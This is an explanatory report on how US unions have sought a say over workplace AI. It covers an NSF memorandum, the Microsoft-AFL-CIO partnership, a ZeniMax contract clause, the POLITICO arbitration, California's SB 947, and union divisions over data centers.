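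Jyotishi (2025), in *Why AI Researchers Need To Hear More From Workers and Unions*, wrote that unions also need to learn more about how technology is developed. Because only about a tenth of Americans belong to unions, he also wanted collaborations that go beyond bargaining within individual unions, such as public deliberation forums. He asked Congress to write the NSF program Enabling Partnerships to Increase Innovation Capacity into law and give it more money for teams of unions, companies and university researchers.

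Ballantyne and her co-authors wanted better workforce data, mainly from the Department of Labor. They wanted its Bureau of Labor Statistics to regularly update a July 2022 report on occupations that some people considered at risk from automation. They also wanted surveys of the tasks people do and the technology they use. A hotel can employ the same number of housekeepers before and after an app starts choosing the order of their rooms, so a count of jobs would not show the change. Ballantyne and her co-authors complained, too, that companies don't have to publish their workers' job classifications. Better data would help officials decide where to act, but it would not give workers a say. The request for data was the least contentious of her four, and NAIAC, including its technology executives, had already backed the department's efforts to modernize its data.

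Stronger bargaining rights would have to come from Congress. The article has only a few sentences on them and doesn't name a bill, yet this proposal would probably change the most because, unlike a condition on research grants, bargaining can cover privately built software, as the West Coast housekeepers' contract did. Congress has been slow to act. In 2026, after Ballantyne had left, the Technology Institute signed a joint letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, still asking Congress to protect workers from harmful uses of AI.

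### The National Science Foundation agreement

Ballantyne came closest to getting what she asked for in September 2024, when the NSF, the AFL-CIO and the Technology Institute signed a memorandum of understanding. The NSF agreed to work with unions on emerging technologies, share information about its funding priorities, and coordinate programs, outreach and science education with them. The institute would connect researchers with frontline workers in fields such as AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. According to New America's *Labor Meets Science Policy* (2024), the agreement was to last five years and was the first of its kind.

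Neither that summary nor Ballantyne's article mentions a budget or a new condition for grantees. In July 2025, Jyotishi still cited the memorandum as a model for other agencies, but he named no project that had come out of it. No results appear to have been published since. The NSF doesn't seem to have announced an end to the agreement, so it may formally run until September 2029.

By then, Jyotishi noted, Trump was pushing for steep cuts to both research funding and worker protections. The labor provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act outlasted the change of administration because a president can't repeal a law alone, but an agency with less money and little interest in unions can do very little under them.

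In 2026, the NSF signed another memorandum about AI and workers, this time with the Department of Labor. It supports an effort to expand access to AI knowledge, tools and training, for which the NSF planned to make up to $224 million available, according to the department's *US Department of Labor, National Science Foundation announce collaborative efforts*. The effort may well help people find or keep jobs, but it is close to the approach the AFL-CIO called insufficient in 2024, because workers learn to use AI without necessarily having any influence over its design.

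NAIAC still exists, at least formally. On January 28, 2025, eight days after the inauguration, its members voted for a draft report advising the new administration in ten areas, according to Akin's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* (2025). The terms of Ballantyne and the other remaining original members ended that April. Four members appointed by the Commerce Department in September 2024 had terms running to 2027.

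The second Trump administration has ended more than 100 science-focused advisory committees, according to a count by the journal Nature cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). NAIAC has some protection because an act of Congress requires it. But in July 2026, NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page listed no scheduled meetings and no members, though it gave an address for requesting a member list. NIST was still inviting nominations and told candidates they might have to advise on Trump's AI Action Plan.

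## How much say over AI can unions gain through partnerships, contracts and laws?

In December 2023 the AFL-CIO and Microsoft agreed to work together on AI. Ballantyne's 2024 article in Issues in Science and Technology presented the agreement as a promising way to bring workers into research and development. The agreement gave union leaders access to Microsoft's developers, but apparently no way to make the company act on what they told it. Unions have gained more say through contracts, which bind one employer, and state laws, which bind many. The table compares the partnership with a contract at Microsoft's subsidiary ZeniMax and a California law, SB 947.

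| | Microsoft partnership | ZeniMax contract | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Union leaders and workers who take part; Microsoft's own employees, if they want a union | A few hundred video game workers | Workers in California, with or without a union |
| When workers have a say | While Microsoft develops a product | When Microsoft introduces AI that affects their work | While lawmakers write the bill |
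| If the employer refuses | The announcement mentions no penalty | The union can file a grievance, which may go to an arbitrator | The employer faces legal penalties |

### The Microsoft partnership

Microsoft (2023) announced three goals: teaching union leaders and workers about AI, bringing workers' and union leaders' experience to AI developers, and supporting public policies on technology skills. Microsoft's experts would begin with classes that winter and hold workshops for particular occupations through 2026. Developers and union leaders would meet at summits to "co-design" technology. The Technology Institute was to create training material with Microsoft.

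The announcement of the agreement quotes Shuler and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and doesn't mention Ballantyne. As director she presumably oversaw the institute's share of the work, but her article appears to be the only public link between her and the deal.

The agreement includes a neutrality framework, which sets out how an employer will respect workers' freedom to decide whether to form or join a union. American employers may legally campaign against a union, for example by holding meetings where managers urge staff to vote no. Microsoft agreed to stay neutral when its employees show interest in joining an AFL-CIO union, according to *Microsoft-AFL-CIO AI Partnership Includes Pathbreaking Union Neutrality Pledge*, by the HR Policy Association, an employers' group. This is a valuable concession, but it concerns organizing rather than AI, and it doesn't bind Microsoft's customers,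 such as a hospital that buys its software.

A neutrality agreement can be an enforceable contract if the two sides write it as one. Neither Microsoft nor the AFL-CIO seems to have published the full text of theirs, so it is unclear what a union could do if the company broke the agreement. The commitments on product design look weaker, because Microsoft promised only to meet workers and take their feedback, which it could do without changing any product.

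In 2024 the partners held a two-day summit, closed to the press, at Microsoft's headquarters with leaders of unions for teachers, nurses, electrical workers and others. When GeekWire asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Smith pointed to work with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) on automating chores such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations. Teachers may well like that feature, but Microsoft sells both programs and had good reason to build it anyway. The feature also doesn't address the problem Shuler raised, that hospitals might use AI to give each nurse more patients. When asked about disagreements with Microsoft, Shuler said there had been none yet.

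The partnership still existed in April 2026, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). By then Microsoft was also offering free AI courses with North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of construction unions. Microsoft's work with unions has therefore produced training, but neither partner appears to have published an example of a product that Microsoft changed or dropped because a union objected.

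### A clause in a contract

The Communications Workers of America (CWA) got firmer terms from Microsoft in its contract for quality-assurance testers at ZeniMax, the developer of The Elder Scrolls Online. Microsoft must tell the union whenever AI or other automation "may impact work performed" by its members and, if the union asks, negotiate over the impact on employees. The clause, quoted in a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal (2023), also incorporates Microsoft's AI principles, such as treating people fairly.

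CWA negotiated this language before the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced their partnership, so the partnership didn't produce it. CWA had its own, earlier neutrality agreement with Microsoft. The clause became binding only on June 20, 2025, when members ratified the whole contract, Microsoft's first with a union in the United States, according to Tech Edition's *ZeniMax QA workers secure first-ever U.S. union contract with Microsoft*.

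If Microsoft introduces a program that finds bugs without a tester, it has to notify the union, which can bargain over retraining, workloads or who checks the program's reports. But nothing in CWA's *Summary of Tentative Agreement* (2025) allows the union to veto the program. The company keeps the right to decide on operations and layoffs, and the union promises not to strike during the contract. If Microsoft lays testers off, it must give the union 60 days' notice and pay at least four weeks' severance.

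The terms on outsourcing are much stronger than those on AI. Microsoft may send testing work to another firm, but not if that leads to layoffs or shorter hours for the testers. CWA's summary lists no such promise about AI.

The clause also applies at the late stage Kochan complained about, after the company has made the key decisions. A joint committee of managers and workers can discuss AI sooner, but as summarized, it has no power to decide anything.

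POLITICO and its journalists had a dispute over a clause of this kind. The journalists' contract, ratified in 2024, required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would materially affect their jobs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. The contract also required human oversight. POLITICO introduced two tools anyway. One published unedited summaries of live political events, and the other wrote policy reports for subscribers.

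The union first filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favor in November 2025. After months of further talks, the company agreed to shut down the report writer and not to bring back the live summaries, as the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). No union is known to have got as much from the Microsoft partnership, though the ruling alone took 15 months. POLITICO had also made the union's case easy by skipping the notice and bargaining. If it had done both and had editors check the output, the union might have had to accept the tools.

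AI clauses are now common in journalism contracts. CWA's *It's in Your Contract* counts 58 ratified NewsGuild contracts that address AI. Nurses have had a harder time. Hsu (2026) reported in *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* that their largest union, National Nurses United, has persuaded some hospitals to negotiate over software that estimates how much care patients need, but hasn't been able to stop hospitals from using such systems.

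### Workers without a union

Most American workers can't use any of these clauses because they aren't covered by a union contract. In 2025, 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers belonged to a union, half the 1983 rate, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members Summary* (2026). In the private sector, 5.9 percent were members. Unions represented 11.2 percent of all wage and salary workers, including nonmembers covered by union contracts.

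Union membership is lowest in some of the office work that AI does best. The rate was 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance, and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services. A bank analyst whose employer brings in an AI system will almost certainly have no union to bargain over it. Ballantyne's approach wouldn't help the analyst either, unless a union in another industry happened to raise the same problem.

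One answer is to make unions easier to form, and another is to bargain for whole industries at once. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* argues for sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers all the employers in an industry, and for industry standard boards, which set minimum terms. Under either system, the analyst could be covered without her coworkers first having to win a union election. Both systems would need new legislation to spread widely.

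### California's laws

State laws already cover some of these workers. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). If software flags a warehouse worker as too slow, for example, a manager might have to check whether the worker's scanner was broken that day.

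The employer must also notify workers and give them access to data when it relies primarily on such a system. These duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an analysis by lawyers for employers. An earlier version of the bill provided for enforcement by the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, as well as civil lawsuits, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature, 2026). When these duties apply will depend largely on how "primarily" is interpreted, because an employer can argue that the software's score was only one factor among several.

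Newsom signed three related bills the same day. SB 951 requires employers to include information about AI in the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. The other two restrict surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and ban surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms, with some exceptions.

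None of the four bills gives workers a part in designing or choosing software. Workers' influence came earlier, through the unions that lobbied for the bills. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), the AFL-CIO's state body, sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters after Newsom vetoed a previous version in 2025. Unions can win protections for people they don't represent, at least in a state where they have a lot of political influence.

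The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. A broader objection is that such rules slow the adoption of useful software. A firm that has to write notices, hand over data and pay someone to review each case may give up on the software, even if it would have led to fairer decisions than a supervisor makes. That is a reasonable worry, especially for small firms without lawyers.

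The AFL-CIO usually replies that ignoring workers makes new technology fail, but there is little evidence for that. A better reply is that SB 947 is narrow. It leaves employers free to use AI to write code, plan routes or answer customers, and even to recommend firing someone. Nobody will know what the bill will cost until employers have to comply.

### The AFL-CIO's agenda after Ballantyne

The AFL-CIO launched its Workers First Initiative after Ballantyne had left, but the eight principles in the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keep much of what she argued for. One would require publicly funded AI research to include workers and unions, as her 2024 article proposed. Another would broaden bargaining rights.

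The principles go further than the article on what should happen when AI causes harm. They include a right to appeal automated decisions about pay, scheduling and firing, and protection for workers who override an AI system on professional grounds. Companies whose systems hurt people would face "significant financial penalties". The principles also cover copyright and government purchasing, which the article left out. Their tone toward technology companies is harsher too. The AFL-CIO wrote that elected officials were trusting AI developers to act responsibly "when we know they are failing to protect people from harm". It didn't mention Microsoft or present the partnership as a model.

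Some of this is consistent with Ballantyne's earlier position, since her 2023 joint statement asked for legal remedies and audits. However, there is no evidence that she wrote the principles, which the AFL-CIO said it developed with workers and unions across industries. The shared ideas could easily have come through Wytkind, the interim director, who had been one of her co-authors.

The federation also put more effort into the states. In the summer of 2025 it set up a task force on AI, led by Lorena Gonzalez of the California federation and Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts federation. Ballantyne may still have been director, but the AFL-CIO's announcements don't mention a role for her in it. Gonzalez has called unregulated AI "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity", which is stronger language than NAIAC's 2023 statement on existential risk. California's laws are the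 biggest success so far for either co-chair, and Lynch wants Massachusetts to follow.

The AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, and two other groups led the joint letter that 40 organizations sent to Congress in April 2026. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its campaigns on extreme risks from AI, signed later, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026).

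The four groups then began a series of policy briefs. The first, the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, covers unemployment insurance. It proposes a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. This wouldn't give workers a say in the technology, and it would matter most if having a say fails to save their jobs.

Poydock and Sanders wrote the second brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026. They argue that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them win protections. Their reasoning is close to Ballantyne's, but their remedy is more specific. They back the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would make it easier to form unions and would penalize employers who break labor law.

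### Unions that want data centers

The AFL-CIO represents some unions whose members earn their living from the AI boom and others whose members fear for their jobs. Officials told Fortune (2026) that data centers provide at least 40 percent of the building trades' working hours around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of the hours worked by the Washington local of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW). The IBEW has asked its 900,000 members to urge elected officials to oppose any moratorium on data centers.

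Office workers can see the same buildings as a threat. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, has argued that labor should unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) described that exchange and criticized union leaders for not using public opposition to data centers against AI more broadly. Some union members also regard AI as an anti-worker technology that will eventually take their jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

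Critics who think unions cooperate too readily can point to plenty of deals. In March 2026, the building trades announced a training partnership with OpenAI, followed the next month by an agreement on building a data center campus in Michigan for OpenAI and Oracle. The AFT works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, doesn't support a national moratorium, although she appeared at an event where Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill for one. Mills Rodrigo wrote that union construction contracts have paid "political dividends" for technology companies, because the unions that build data centers have fought proposals to restrict them. Partnerships can therefore also give companies influence over unions.

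Shuler replies that many members are excited to use AI and that the movement is "anti-greed" rather than anti-technology. Don Slaiman, the IBEW local's political coordinator, rejects the claim that data centers bring only temporary work. He told Hsu that his union has contracts that run years into the future and that its members will keep upgrading the centers' equipment.

A pause on data center construction wouldn't by itself give an office worker any say over her employer's software, which can run in existing data centers. It might give unions something to bargain with, because AI companies badly need electricians. But the electricians would have to give up their own work to protect other people's, and the AFL-CIO has no power to make them.
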